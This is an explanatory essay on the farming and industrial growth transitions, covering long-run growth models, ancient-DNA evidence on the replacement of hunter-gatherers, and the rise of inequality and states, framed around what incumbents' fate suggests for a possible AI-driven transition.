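# Who kept control during past accelerations of economic growth, and what this suggests about AI

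## What were the past accelerations, and what does it mean to keep control?

The world economy has grown throughout human history, but at very different speeds. Its size is measured by gross world product, the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year. When everyone was a hunter-gatherer (or forager), living mainly from wild plants and animals, gross world product took something like 200,000 years to double. Once farming had spread, the doubling time fell to about a thousand years, and it is now about twenty. A long period with a roughly steady doubling time is called a growth mode, and a change to a much faster mode is called a growth transition. On the usual count there have been two transitions: the spread of farming from about 10,000 BCE, and industrialisation from the eighteenth century.

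Both transitions moved wealth and power from some groups of people to others. The incumbents, meaning those who held wealth or power before the transition began, sometimes lost out and sometimes came through rather well. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could bring a third transition, and they look to the first two for hints about whether humans would keep their influence through it. There are only two cases, and the older one began before writing existed, so the quality of the numbers matters.

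### The growth record

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled one of the few series that go back a million years. The table shows a selection from it, and the doubling times in the last column are calculated from his output figures.

| Year | People (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | World product (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average doubling time since the row above (years) |
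|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 400 | 0.05 | |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | 198,000 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 15,000 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 950 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 1,600 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 420 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 220 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 49 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 39 |
| 1973 | 3,923 | 4,081 | 16,009 | 14 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 21 |

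Until 1820, nearly all of this growth came from population, which rose about 260-fold from 10,000 BCE while income per person less than doubled. Growth also did not accelerate steadily. It was slower in the first thousand years CE than in the five thousand before them, and it has been slower since 1973 than in the decades just after the Second World War.

No national accounts exist for early periods, so each early figure is a guess about population multiplied by a guess about income per person. For population, Roodman used a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey for the years before 10,000 BCE, and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history from then to 1400. For income, he put everyone before farming at $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. This follows the Malthusian reasoning that where food limits population, a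 better harvest soon leads to more people, and income per person falls back to where it was. Maddison offered world figures for only two dates before 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income moved with population. He points out that this assumption can be wrong, since income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, yet world income in his series falls between 1300 and 1400.

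The economist Brad De Long, who made the first million-year series in 1998, used a different method. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he extended that relation back into prehistory. Roodman dropped this method because the relation came from decades when the world was escaping the Malthusian trap. The method also showed income rising between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison later published estimates showing a fall.

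Roodman's error bands for the output totals, borrowed from a database built for climate modelling, are plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. Errors within these bands could change the growth record substantially. If output in 1 CE was 50% higher than the table shows, the world economy barely grew over the next thousand years, whereas if it was 50% lower, output doubled about every 620 years. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures.

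In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tried to trace the population figures in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, all the figures between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book by McEvedy and Jones. Roodman relied on the same book for those millennia.

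### Steps or a smooth curve

Most people who learn about the two revolutions picture a staircase. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper that he revised in 2000, turned that picture into a model. Robin Hanson, an economist, took De Long's series, replaced its oldest population figures, and looked for a small set of steady growth processes that would reproduce it when added together:

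world product = a₁ · 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ · 2^(t/d₂) + …

Each d is a doubling time. A slow process dominates at first, while a faster one starts tiny inside the same economy and eventually overtakes it. The best fit needed four terms. Three of them represented economies based on hunting, which doubled every 230,000 years, farming, every 860, and industry, every 15. The fourth fell between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and Hanson found it hard to interpret. It seemed to be needed only because the transition to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to fit.

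In a second fit, which he preferred, Hanson joined the modes with a formula that economists use to describe how far one thing can replace another:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch from one mode to the next sharper, while an a below 1 makes it slower, with each mode helping the other grow. Three modes were now enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. The switch to farming came out sharp (a = 2.4) and the switch to industry very gradual (a = 0.094). Hanson's explanation is that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial technology. If he is right, incumbents who own something the new mode replaces have little left to bargain with, while those who own something it needs may see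 their property gain value.

The 6.3-year figure is doubtful. It means growth of about 11% a year, which the world as a whole has never come near. Hanson argued that the world was still in mid-transition and would reach the halfway point around 2020. His formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year at that point, but growth in 2019 was 2.9% in Roodman's series. De Long added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but that explains only 0.7 percentage points of the gap. The 15-year figure has held up better, and the plain sum that produced it also did better in Hanson's own test. Using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century and his preferred version predicted 22-fold, compared with 37-fold in his series.

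The hunting figure is even less reliable. Hanson had two data points for the period before 10,000 BCE. The first, about 10,000 people two million years ago, is a genetic estimate of the breeding population, not of everyone alive. The second, half a million people, comes from a 1984 calculation that seems to contain an error. Roodman noticed that the paper's area and density multiply to 9.65 million.

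The rival picture has no steps in it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman works with the same kind of equation, applied to gross world product:

growth rate = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the world economy and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate is the same at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. The usual reason for expecting this is that more people and more output lead to more new ideas, which raise output again. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman did this work, explains that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate.

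Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes under 14, the one after that takes about nine, and the infinite series of doublings takes 63 years in total. In the same way, any B above zero makes y reach infinity at a finite date, and a smaller B only makes that date later.

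Roodman's full model adds random shocks that affect later growth, so it produces a range of possible histories. The median date for the explosion is 2047. He does not take the prediction of infinite output literally, partly because the energy reaching the earth limits production. He sees it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

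The equation also fits poorly in two important periods. With Roodman's fitted values, it implies growth of roughly 1% a year between 1870 and 1913, when the actual rate was 2.1%, and about 7% in 2019, when the actual rate was 2.9%. Roodman himself reports that growth was faster than his curve predicts during the industrial revolution and has been slower since 1960. When he included the million years before farming, the fitted model gave a 98% chance that humanity's economy would never have taken off.

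### What the dispute is about

Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the start of farming to the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. This is a natural way to read De Long's series, and AI Impacts reads it that way in *Historical economic growth trends*. Garfinkel found almost no support for the claim in the premodern evidence. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700, the exponent could have been anything from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero. He puts little weight even on this result because the population figures are so poor.

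He leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback started, and growth rose from a low level to a high one over a few centuries. He argues that if more people produce more ideas, the industrial revolution should have been more likely in China, which had roughly thirty times Britain's population and comparable technology. But it happened in Britain, while China saw very little technical progress. He also points out that before coal, nearly all the power for making or moving things came from plants, through muscle or firewood, which put a soft limit on output that more people could not raise.

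Roodman replied under Garfinkel's post that it spent too much effort on whether B equals 1, when the question that matters is whether B is above zero. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also objected that saying one model fits "better" means little until someone states what kind of random error each model allows. He conceded the main point, that growth may well come in episodes, because his own model, fitted to data up to 1700, implied only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. But he did not think that episodes make the future any calmer. If Hanson's staircase is extended by one more step of the usual height, the economy ends up doubling every one to two and a half weeks.

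In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that three separate exponentials fit the centuries since 1500 badly, even though they have more adjustable parameters than one curve and should therefore fit better. He agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are nearly worthless. Discarding them removes some of the evidence for smooth acceleration, but also some of the best evidence against it, which was the slow growth of the first millennium.

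Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written by someone whose broader argument relies on accelerating growth, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for it. That seems about right, though perhaps slightly generous for the period before 1500. Growth is far faster now than it was in 1500, and it was faster among farmers than among foragers, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether it rose steadily in between.

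The dispute matters less for questions of power than one might expect, because neither side rules out another acceleration. Garfinkel says that a forecaster who knew only that growth had jumped twice should give better than even odds to at least one more jump. This is an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the record of similar past cases rather than the details of the present one. But the dispute does affect what counts as a case. If growth jumped twice, there are two transitions to study, each followed by a long settled period that shows who ended up with power. If growth accelerated smoothly, historians chose where to divide "before" from "after" in a single process, and each generation of incumbents has had less time to adjust than the last.

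It also bears on who gets ahead. An acceleration that starts in one place, as Garfinkel thinks the industrial one did, gives that place a head start, although Hanson has argued that early adopters gained less with each acceleration. A law about the size of the world economy doesn't distinguish between places or owners, so we have to look at the groups that make up the total. Christiano suggested that jumps in the world figures appear when a small group has outgrown everyone else for so long that it becomes large enough to affect the total. Hanson describes his modes similarly, as a new sector growing at its own pace inside an old one. On either picture of the total, then, what matters to incumbents is how fast they grow relative to others.

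### Four kinds of control

"Keeping control" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about the past cases often have different ones in mind.

| Kind of control | What would show that a group kept it | Levels at which it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Survival as a group | Living descendants, or people who still follow the same way of life | Family line, population, species |
| Share of wealth | The fraction of all land, capital or income that the group owns | Family line, class, country, population |
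| Political power | Offices, votes, armed force, a say in the law | Family line, class, country, population |
| Steering the transition | Evidence that the group chose its pace or direction, and that the choice had an effect | Class, country, species |

A group can easily do well by one of these measures and badly by another. If foragers' daughters marry into farming villages, the foragers may have many descendants a thousand years later, even though nobody hunts for a living and the old hunting grounds are planted with wheat. Whether the foragers survived depends on whether one counts genes or ways of life. A landowner who sells at the right moment and buys railway shares may have rich grandchildren even if landowners as a class lose control of parliament. Conversely, a ruling family can keep the throne while its country goes from a large share of the world economy to a small one.

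Whether a group kept control can depend on whether we look at families, classes or the whole species. A class may hold the same share of wealth for two centuries while nearly every family in it drops out and is replaced by another. In that case the class kept control, but most of the original families lost it. The past cases provide almost no evidence at the level of the species, because all the winners and losers were human. Any evidence they hold about losing control has to come from groups within the species, such as classes and families.

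Wealth also differs in kind from other forms of control. Shares of wealth add up to 100%, so whatever share one group loses, another must gain. But a transition may run its course without anyone steering it, in which case the incumbents had no control over it to lose.

### How a share shrinks

Incumbents can lose most of their share of wealth without anybody taking anything from them. Suppose that all their wealth, W, sits in an old sector growing at a rate g_old, and everyone else's wealth, V, sits in a new sector growing at g_new. After T years the incumbents have W · exp(g_old · T) and the others have V · exp(g_new · T). Dividing the first by the second gives

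ratio after T years = (W / V) · exp(−(g_new − g_old) · T)

The incumbents' relative position depends only on where they started, the gap between the two growth rates, and how much time has passed. The growth rate of their own wealth matters only through that gap.

Suppose the incumbents begin with 70% of all wealth, in a sector growing by 0.5% a year, while the remaining 30% grows by 2.5% a year. The ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at 70 to 30, or 2.33. Because their wealth grows two percentage points more slowly, over a century the ratio is multiplied by exp(−2), or 0.135, and falls to 0.32. The incumbents lose their majority after 42 years and hold about 24% of all wealth after 100, though they are 65% richer than when they started.

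Now suppose the incumbents had moved half their wealth into the new sector at the outset. After a century they would hold about 57% of all wealth. Their share would never fall below about 54%, because the old sector eventually becomes negligible and they own 35 of the 65 units that started in the new one. How much of the new sector an incumbent owns early on therefore determines its long-run share. If the incumbents instead wait 42 years, until they are down to half of all wealth, and only then move half of what they have, they end up with a third.

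A wider gap in growth rates changes only the time available. If the new sector outgrows the old by 30 percentage points a year instead of two, the fall from 70% to 24% takes under seven years, and the majority is lost in less than three. A family, court or legislature that could respond within a generation has plenty of time when the gap is two points, but hardly any when it is 30.

The formula ignores taxes, confiscation and spending, and it assumes that growth rates stay constant. It also assumes that incumbents can buy into the new sector at today's prices. If everybody can see what is coming, those prices will already have risen, and moving will preserve much less of their share. The fixed growth rate for the old sector is the assumption most likely to fail in the incumbents' favour. If the new mode needs what they own, as Hanson thinks industry needed farming, growth in the new sector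 raises the value of the old, and the gap is smaller than it first appears. But g_old can turn negative if the new mode simply replaces the old.

This arithmetic applies to people as well as money. At subsistence, output and population rise together, so Hanson's 860-year doubling time for farming is roughly a doubling time for farmers. If farmers started as 1% of humanity and forager numbers stayed almost flat, farmers would need about 5,700 years to become half. Over a seventy-year life, their share would rise from 1% to 1.06%, too little for any forager to notice. A sector that doubles every 15 years would grow from 1% to half in about a century, and one that doubles every two weeks would do so in three months.

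## What happened to hunter-gatherers when farming spread?

In most of Europe, descendants of farmers from elsewhere replaced the local foragers. Some foragers took up farming, and others, mostly in wet, cold, dry or remote places, kept foraging for thousands of years. Archaeologists argued for over a century about how common each outcome was, because a polished axe or a charred grain looks the same whether an immigrant farmer or a forager who had taken up farming left it behind. DNA from ancient skeletons has settled much of that argument for Europe, but it has not established how the foragers disappeared.

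### Telling migrants from converts

The method works because western Europe's foragers differed genetically from the people of western Anatolia and the Aegean, who brought farming to Europe. The first farmers in a valley should resemble its last foragers if those foragers learned to farm from their neighbours, or Anatolians if farmers moved in. Geneticists look for the mixture of source populations that best reproduces a person's genome, and report it as ancestry shares, such as 74% farmer and 26% forager.

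Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons and mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to all their children, so when the two show different ancestry, geneticists can tell whether men or women married in. Inherited stretches of DNA also break up a little in each generation, so long stretches of forager DNA in a farmer point to a forager among recent ancestors. Geneticists can still miss a migration if the migrants were genetically similar to the locals or left no children (*The genomic footprints of migration*, 2025).

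Farmers could end up with a large share of hunter-gatherer ancestry even if they rarely intermarried with locals, because a little mixing at each stage of a long migration can add up. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*. They simulated the spread of farmers from Anatolia into central Europe and compared the results with the genomes of 67 people. If farmers took 5% of their ancestry from locals at every stage, their original ancestry would fall to about half after 14 stages (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49).

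A small share of forager ancestry can also be misleading. Tsoupas and colleagues estimated that the farmers' breeding population was about five times as large as the foragers' in any one area. If groups of those relative sizes merged completely and peacefully, their descendants would have only about 17% forager ancestry. A low share could therefore result from massacre or epidemic, or from a small population marrying into a larger one. Archaeologists need other evidence to distinguish these causes, such as wounds on bones or the DNA of pathogens.

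### Replacement in Denmark and Britain

Denmark has the most detailed record. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports DNA sequenced from skeletons spanning 7,300 years. For about 4,500 of those years the foragers stayed genetically almost uniform, even though their tools changed several times. Then, around 3950 BCE, people with Anatolian farmer ancestry arrived. Chemical traces in the bones show that diets switched abruptly from seafood to food from the land, and pollen from a lake on the island of Zealand shows that farmers cleared the old forest.

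The early Danish farmers had between 10% and 35% forager ancestry, mostly from foragers elsewhere in Europe whom the farmers' ancestors had met before reaching Denmark. Danish foragers contributed less than about 10%, and only to some of the farmers, mostly people who lived 500 years or more after the first arrivals.

At least one local forager adopted the farmers' way of life. A man buried at Dragsholm around the time farming arrived had forager ancestry, but he ate a farmer's diet and had farmers' goods in his grave. Foragers like him lived alongside the newcomers for decades, perhaps centuries. Allentoft and colleagues say they do not know how the rest disappeared. The title of Lund University's press release about the same research, *Scandinavia's first farmers slaughtered hunter-gatherer population*, is far more definite than the genomes can support.

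In Britain the change came at about the same time and went much the same way. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared six foragers with 67 people from the farming period, and found that the farming-period group had about 74% Aegean farmer ancestry on average. Most of the remaining quarter was already present in the early farmers of Iberia, who were closely related to Britain's farmers. Brace and colleagues found signs of recent mixing only in western Scotland, where two people from a cave had forager ancestors roughly four generations back, although the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate. Mixing may have been so limited because Britain had very few foragers by then, in which case farmers could have replaced them without much contact.

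### Places where foragers held on

Farmers did not replace hunter-gatherers everywhere, even in Europe. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, a 2023 study of 56 people from central and eastern Europe, found that the population of Ukraine's lower Dnipro valley stayed genetically continuous for 4,000 years, including the period when farming spread elsewhere. People on parts of the Baltic coast also never gained much farmer ancestry.

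Forager ancestry persisted in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse rivers. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) uses genomes from 112 people who lived in the region between 8500 and 1700 BCE. After some farming began there, forager ancestry settled at about 40% to 50% and stayed high until roughly 2500 BCE, while in most of central and western Europe it had fallen below 30%. All 43 men from the early and middle farming period had Y chromosomes typical of foragers, whereas 50 of 71 maternal lineages probably came from farmers.

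The most likely explanation is that women from farming villages joined forager communities and brought some knowledge of crops and animals. These communities lived on dunes and river banks among peat bogs, where the farming methods used on the fertile soils further south worked badly. They grew a little food and kept hunting and fishing. About half of their ancestry came from farmers, but they had kept their male lines of descent, their territory and much of their way of life.

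On the Baltic island of Gotland, foragers outlasted farmers. Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers*, compared six farmers from a stone tomb with 19 coastal foragers. The two groups shared the island for more than 500 years, but after about 2700 BCE only the forager culture remained. The foragers had around 30% farmer-related ancestry, most of it from mixing before their culture reached Gotland. Fraser and colleagues also found plague bacteria in people from both groups, but it is unknown whether disease helped end the farming settlements.

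A later migration eventually displaced the Rhine-Meuse communities too. From about 2500 BCE, newcomers with ancestry from the grasslands north of the Black Sea replaced 82% to 87% of the local ancestry. People from the Rhine-Meuse region then spread to Britain and replaced at least 90% of the local farmers' ancestry. Newcomers with grassland ancestry had already displaced Denmark's farmers, about a thousand years after those farmers displaced the foragers.

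The newcomers farmed and herded, as did the people they replaced, so a population could almost disappear without a change of growth mode. Some of what happened to foragers may therefore have resulted from ordinary prehistoric migration and had little to do with foraging. The cause of the later replacements is also unclear. For Britain, Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, proposed two social processes that could each explain the same genetic turnover.

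Foragers known as the Jomon had lived in Japan for more than ten thousand years when migrants from the Korean peninsula brought wet-rice farming to the south-west, early in the first millennium BCE. In 2021 the geneticist Niall Cooke and colleagues put Jomon ancestry among present-day Japanese at about 13%, but much of the dilution seems to have come after farming was established. Two early skeletons from the farming period had roughly half Jomon ancestry, and Cooke and colleagues inferred a second large migration over a thousand years after rice arrived. The first rice farmers therefore seem to have replaced the Jomon less completely than farmers replaced foragers in Denmark.

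Rice farming did not take hold on the cold northern island of Hokkaido. The Ainu, who have far more Jomon ancestry than other Japanese, lived there mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and grew some millet, until Japan annexed the island in 1869.

### Why farmers came to outnumber foragers

An obvious explanation for the spread of farming is that it was a better way to make a living. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested this by estimating the food that an hour of work produced. Samuel Bowles, an economist, used records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools, together with archaeological evidence. His measure for farmers was roughly

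return per hour = (calories left after losses × risk discount) / (field work + processing work)

Several factors reduce farming's apparent advantage over foraging. About 10% of stored grain spoils, and farmers must keep some back as seed. Husking and grinding sometimes take half or more of the total work. Each hour of field work counts as slightly more than an hour because the food arrives months later. People who depend on a couple of crops suffer more from a bad year than people who eat many wild species. Bowles estimated that this risk was equivalent to losing 8% of output for farmers and 2% for foragers.

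Bowles found that early farmers were probably less productive per hour than the foragers they replaced. The Santa Fe Institute (2011), where he works, put the foragers' advantage at about 50%, which implies that farming yielded about two-thirds as much food as foraging. The Associated Press (2011) reported three-fifths. Neither figure is precise, because Bowles had to infer conditions 10,000 years ago from recent societies. But most of the biases he lists favour the farmers. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved by thousands of years of selection, and recent foragers live on poor land because farming societies took the better places. Many of the first farmers were also smaller and less healthy than earlier foragers.

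Farming did produce more food from each piece of land, and this was enough to shift the balance of population toward farmers. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers, each of whom works four hours a day to get enough to eat. If farming feeds five times as many people but takes 50% more work per meal, the same valley can feed 500 farmers who each work six hours. If 100 farmers settle there and their numbers grow by 0.5% a year, they reach 500 in about 320 years. The farmers are never better off individually, but they go from equaling the foragers in number to outnumbering them five to one.

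Their children then need land of their own, so some move to the next valley and the process starts again. Foragers there face a larger group that clears forest and can put more people into a fight. Bowles thinks population growth and military strength were probably among the main reasons farming spread. As *Spread of the cycles* (2024) explains, foraging yields more food for the work than farming at low population densities, but each extra hour of foraging brings in less as density rises. Past some point, growing crops becomes worthwhile even for people who would have preferred to keep living as they had. Some groups did return to foraging, but a valley with 500 people could not feed them that way.

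The genetic evidence only partly fits Hanson's view that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. Tsoupas and colleagues estimated that in central Europe only about a fifth of the resources the two groups relied on overlapped, perhaps because the first farmers settled where few foragers lived. They also found that mixing between the groups started near zero and increased for about 1,750 years, though their estimates range from about 50 to 3,400 years. Hanson may still be right about the long run, since farmers could leave the foragers' land alone only while they had enough of their own.

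### How long it took, and who kept their land

Farmers began to spread from the Aegean around 6600 BCE and took about 2,600 years to reach Britain and Denmark. They stopped for a thousand years south of Denmark, possibly because rich fishing there supported enough foragers to defend their territory, though nobody has shown this. Once the farmers moved again, the change was fast. Farmer ancestry took about 60 to 390 years to spread from the first region of Britain it reached to the last. Foragers in a particular place could become a minority within a few generations, even if farmers' share of the world's population rose slowly.

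Foragers never disappeared. In 1968 the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore estimated that foragers still made up about 1% of humanity in 1500. By Roodman's population figures, that was roughly 4.4 million people, compared with about four million in 10,000 BCE, when everyone foraged. Both totals are guesses, but they suggest that the number of foragers changed little while their share of humanity fell from 100% to 1%. The displaced groups had lost people and territory, while other foragers had spread into land that farmers did not use, including in the Americas and the Arctic.

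The hunter-gatherers who kept their land and autonomy into recent centuries mostly lived where farming was impossible, unprofitable or far away. The Inuit lived where it was too cold to grow crops, and the San of the Kalahari had too little rain. An ocean separated Aboriginal Australians from most farmers. On the north-west coast of North America, salmon runs fed large settled communities that had little reason to plant grain. These conditions protected hunter-gatherers only until outsiders had both a profitable use for the land and the means to reach it, as the expanding states of the industrial era did.

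### What foragers kept

European foragers overall left many descendants, because farmers absorbed some of them as farming spread, but the foragers in Denmark left very few. Foraging as a way of life ended almost everywhere that crops grew well.

Foragers' wealth was nearly all land. They lost the most productive land, including many of the coasts and river banks where wild food was most plentiful, and kept land that farmers could not use or had not reached. Their share of the world's population and food fell close to zero, but their share of its land fell much less.

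Political power among foragers mostly meant deciding who could use a territory, since they had no parliaments or offices. The Ainu and the Inuit kept this power for thousands of years after farming began elsewhere, and the Rhine-Meuse communities probably kept it until the migrations of the third millennium BCE. But a group could survive without this power. Many forest foragers in central Africa still hunt, yet they speak the languages of neighbouring farmers and often work for them as social inferiors.

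Foragers had the least control over the transition itself. Some kept farming out for a time, and those in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands took up only the parts that suited them, but no forager group is known to have slowed farming's spread beyond its own territory. The Danish foragers may have held their coast for a thousand years, but the farming population to the south kept growing.

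## Who gained power inside farming societies?

Most farmers had no kings for thousands of years after they began to farm. *Transition to agriculture and first state presence* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2021) dates the start of farming and the first state in the territories of 159 present-day countries. Where people had no nearby state to copy, the first state appeared on average 3,406 years after they came to live mainly from crops and herds. For at least the first thousand of those years, their villages were about as equal as foragers' camps. Small elites eventually gained power in most farming societies, but researchers disagree about whether they did so mainly by seizing grain, organising canals or winning wars.

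### How equal foragers were

The usual picture of foragers comes from twentieth-century groups such as the San of the Kalahari. They lived in small bands that moved often, owned little and shared meat widely. If a man tried to give orders, the others would usually mock him, and if he persisted they might leave him or occasionally kill him.

In 2022 the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued that these groups are a poor guide to foragers before farming. Before farmers took the best land, foragers also had rich coasts and riverbanks, where people could settle, store food and pass good fishing spots to their children. Some foraging societies that lived in such places until recent centuries were very unequal. On the north-west coast of North America, nobles controlled fishing sites and held slaves. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly from fishing and had a king who collected tribute.

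The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow went further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), arguing that human society had no single original form. Some peoples changed their political arrangements with the seasons. The Cheyenne and Lakota gave a police force power to punish people during the summer bison hunt and disbanded it afterwards. They also discuss rich burials such as those at Sungir in Russia, where mourners buried a man and two children with thousands of ivory beads more than 30,000 years ago. But a rich grave is weak evidence that anyone ruled, and Graeber and Wengrow do not read these burials as signs of a hereditary nobility.

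Foragers were therefore often, but not always, equal. The unequal groups tended to live where a few people could control a dependable source of food, and farming made such places much more common.

### Crops and property

Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi argued in 2013 that farming and private property had to arise together. If a group shares all its food, someone who spends months clearing and weeding a field gets no more of the harvest than a neighbour who did nothing. But foragers could not easily switch to private ownership first, because nobody can fence in a herd of gazelle or guard berries scattered over many miles. Bowles also estimated that early farming produced no more food per hour of work than foraging, so higher productivity would not have given foragers a reason to change their rules.

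In Bowles and Choi's simulations, groups only occasionally got past this obstacle. They did so because crops, houses and tame animals are easier to mark out and defend than wild food, and groups that respected claims to them did better than others. The simulations show that property could have spread this way, but early villages left little direct evidence of who owned the harvest.

Property also made lasting inequality possible, since parents can leave their children a field but not a share in next year's hunt. Large differences in wealth took much longer to appear.

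### Measuring inequality from houses

Archaeologists cannot observe the incomes of people who left no records, but they can measure their floors. They summarise the differences with the Gini coefficient, which for houses is

Gini = (average difference in size between two houses) / (2 × average house size)

The Gini coefficient of house sizes is 0 if all houses are the same size and approaches 1 if one house has nearly all the space. In a village of ten houses where two are each three times as large as each of the other eight, the Gini is 0.25. If those two are four and a half times as large, it is 0.37.

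*Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) calculates Ginis for 1,173 sites with 47,019 houses, spanning more than 10,000 years. It dates each site by how long farming had been common in the area, to compare regions that took up farming at different times.

| Time since farming became common locally | Sites | Average Gini |
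|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Most of the increase came after the first 1,500 years. The forager average also includes some unequal places, such as settlements on the north-west coast of North America with Ginis of up to 0.38, higher than the average for any farming period.

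The rows do not follow the same places through time. About half the sites in the last row are in West Asia and Cyprus, and none are in the Americas. But Kohler and colleagues found that inequality also rose within Asia, Europe and the Americas individually, although it later fell in Europe. Ortman's *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* suggests that house size tracks income better than accumulated wealth. House size probably understates differences in wealth, and it is an even weaker guide to political power, because a headman with the final say in disputes may live in an ordinary house.

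Inequality rose mainly under two conditions. One was that villages had become part of a hierarchy, with larger towns above them. Farming settlements outside any hierarchy kept a Gini of about 0.25 for thousands of years, while settlements at the top of a hierarchy became steadily more unequal. Kohler and colleagues suggest that moving to a large settlement broke the ties between neighbours who had expected one another to share.

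The other condition was that good land had become scarcer than labour. The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed modelled why this matters. Suppose a worker on the best land produces ten baskets of grain, while unclaimed land nearby yields six. The owner of the best land must offer workers at least six baskets, or they will farm for themselves, so he can keep at most four. If the population grows until the only unclaimed land yields three, he can pay three and keep seven. The owner is now richer and the workers poorer, although nobody has invented anything or taken anything by force.

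### Three thousand years without a state

States came later still. Borcan and colleagues follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as a body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. They also require it to be organised above the level of the tribe, and a full state must have specialised officials and soldiers. They date the first full state to around 3400 BCE, in southern Iraq. They count a delay of 3,400 years from when people mainly lived from farming, so the gap between the first planted crops and the first states was longer.

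The delay between farming and the first state was usually shorter where farming came late. Among countries that did not produce one of the original states, those that began farming a thousand years earlier had a state only about 317 to 430 years earlier, on average. Later societies could copy their neighbours, and outsiders imposed the first state in 72 of the 159 countries.

Social classes seem to have been an intermediate step. Borcan and colleagues compared 65 to 75 cultural regions in 2000 and 1000 BCE and found that those with three or more classes tended to have more layers of government above the village. This is only a correlation, but it fits the house data, in which inequality rose long before most regions had a state.

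Most people continued to live outside states long after the first ones formed. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) cites an estimate by the political scientist James Scott that centralised governments did not rule the majority of humanity until the seventeenth century. That was about five thousand years after the first state and only a century or so before industrialisation.

### Grain that rulers could seize

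The traditional explanation for states is that farming produced a surplus, which fed people who did not farm, such as soldiers and priests. But by Malthusian reasoning, population should grow until no surplus is left. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that rulers created the surplus by taking food from farmers.

A small example shows how a tax can create a surplus. Suppose N farmers in a valley produce 10 × √N units of food and each needs one unit to live. The population settles at 100 farmers, who produce 100 units and eat them all. If a ruler then takes a fifth of every harvest, the population falls to 64 farmers, who produce 80 units. The ruler takes 16 units, enough to feed 16 people who do not farm, and the farmers still have one unit each.

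A ruler can take a share of the harvest only if he can find the food and carry it off. Grain makes this easy because it ripens all at once, keeps for months and packs many calories into a small weight. Cassava can stay in the ground until the family wants to eat it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Scott (2017) writes in *Against the Grain* that "history records no cassava states." Grain also attracts bandits, so farmers might prefer a ruler who takes a fixed share and keeps the bandits away. Scott compares the first states to protection rackets.

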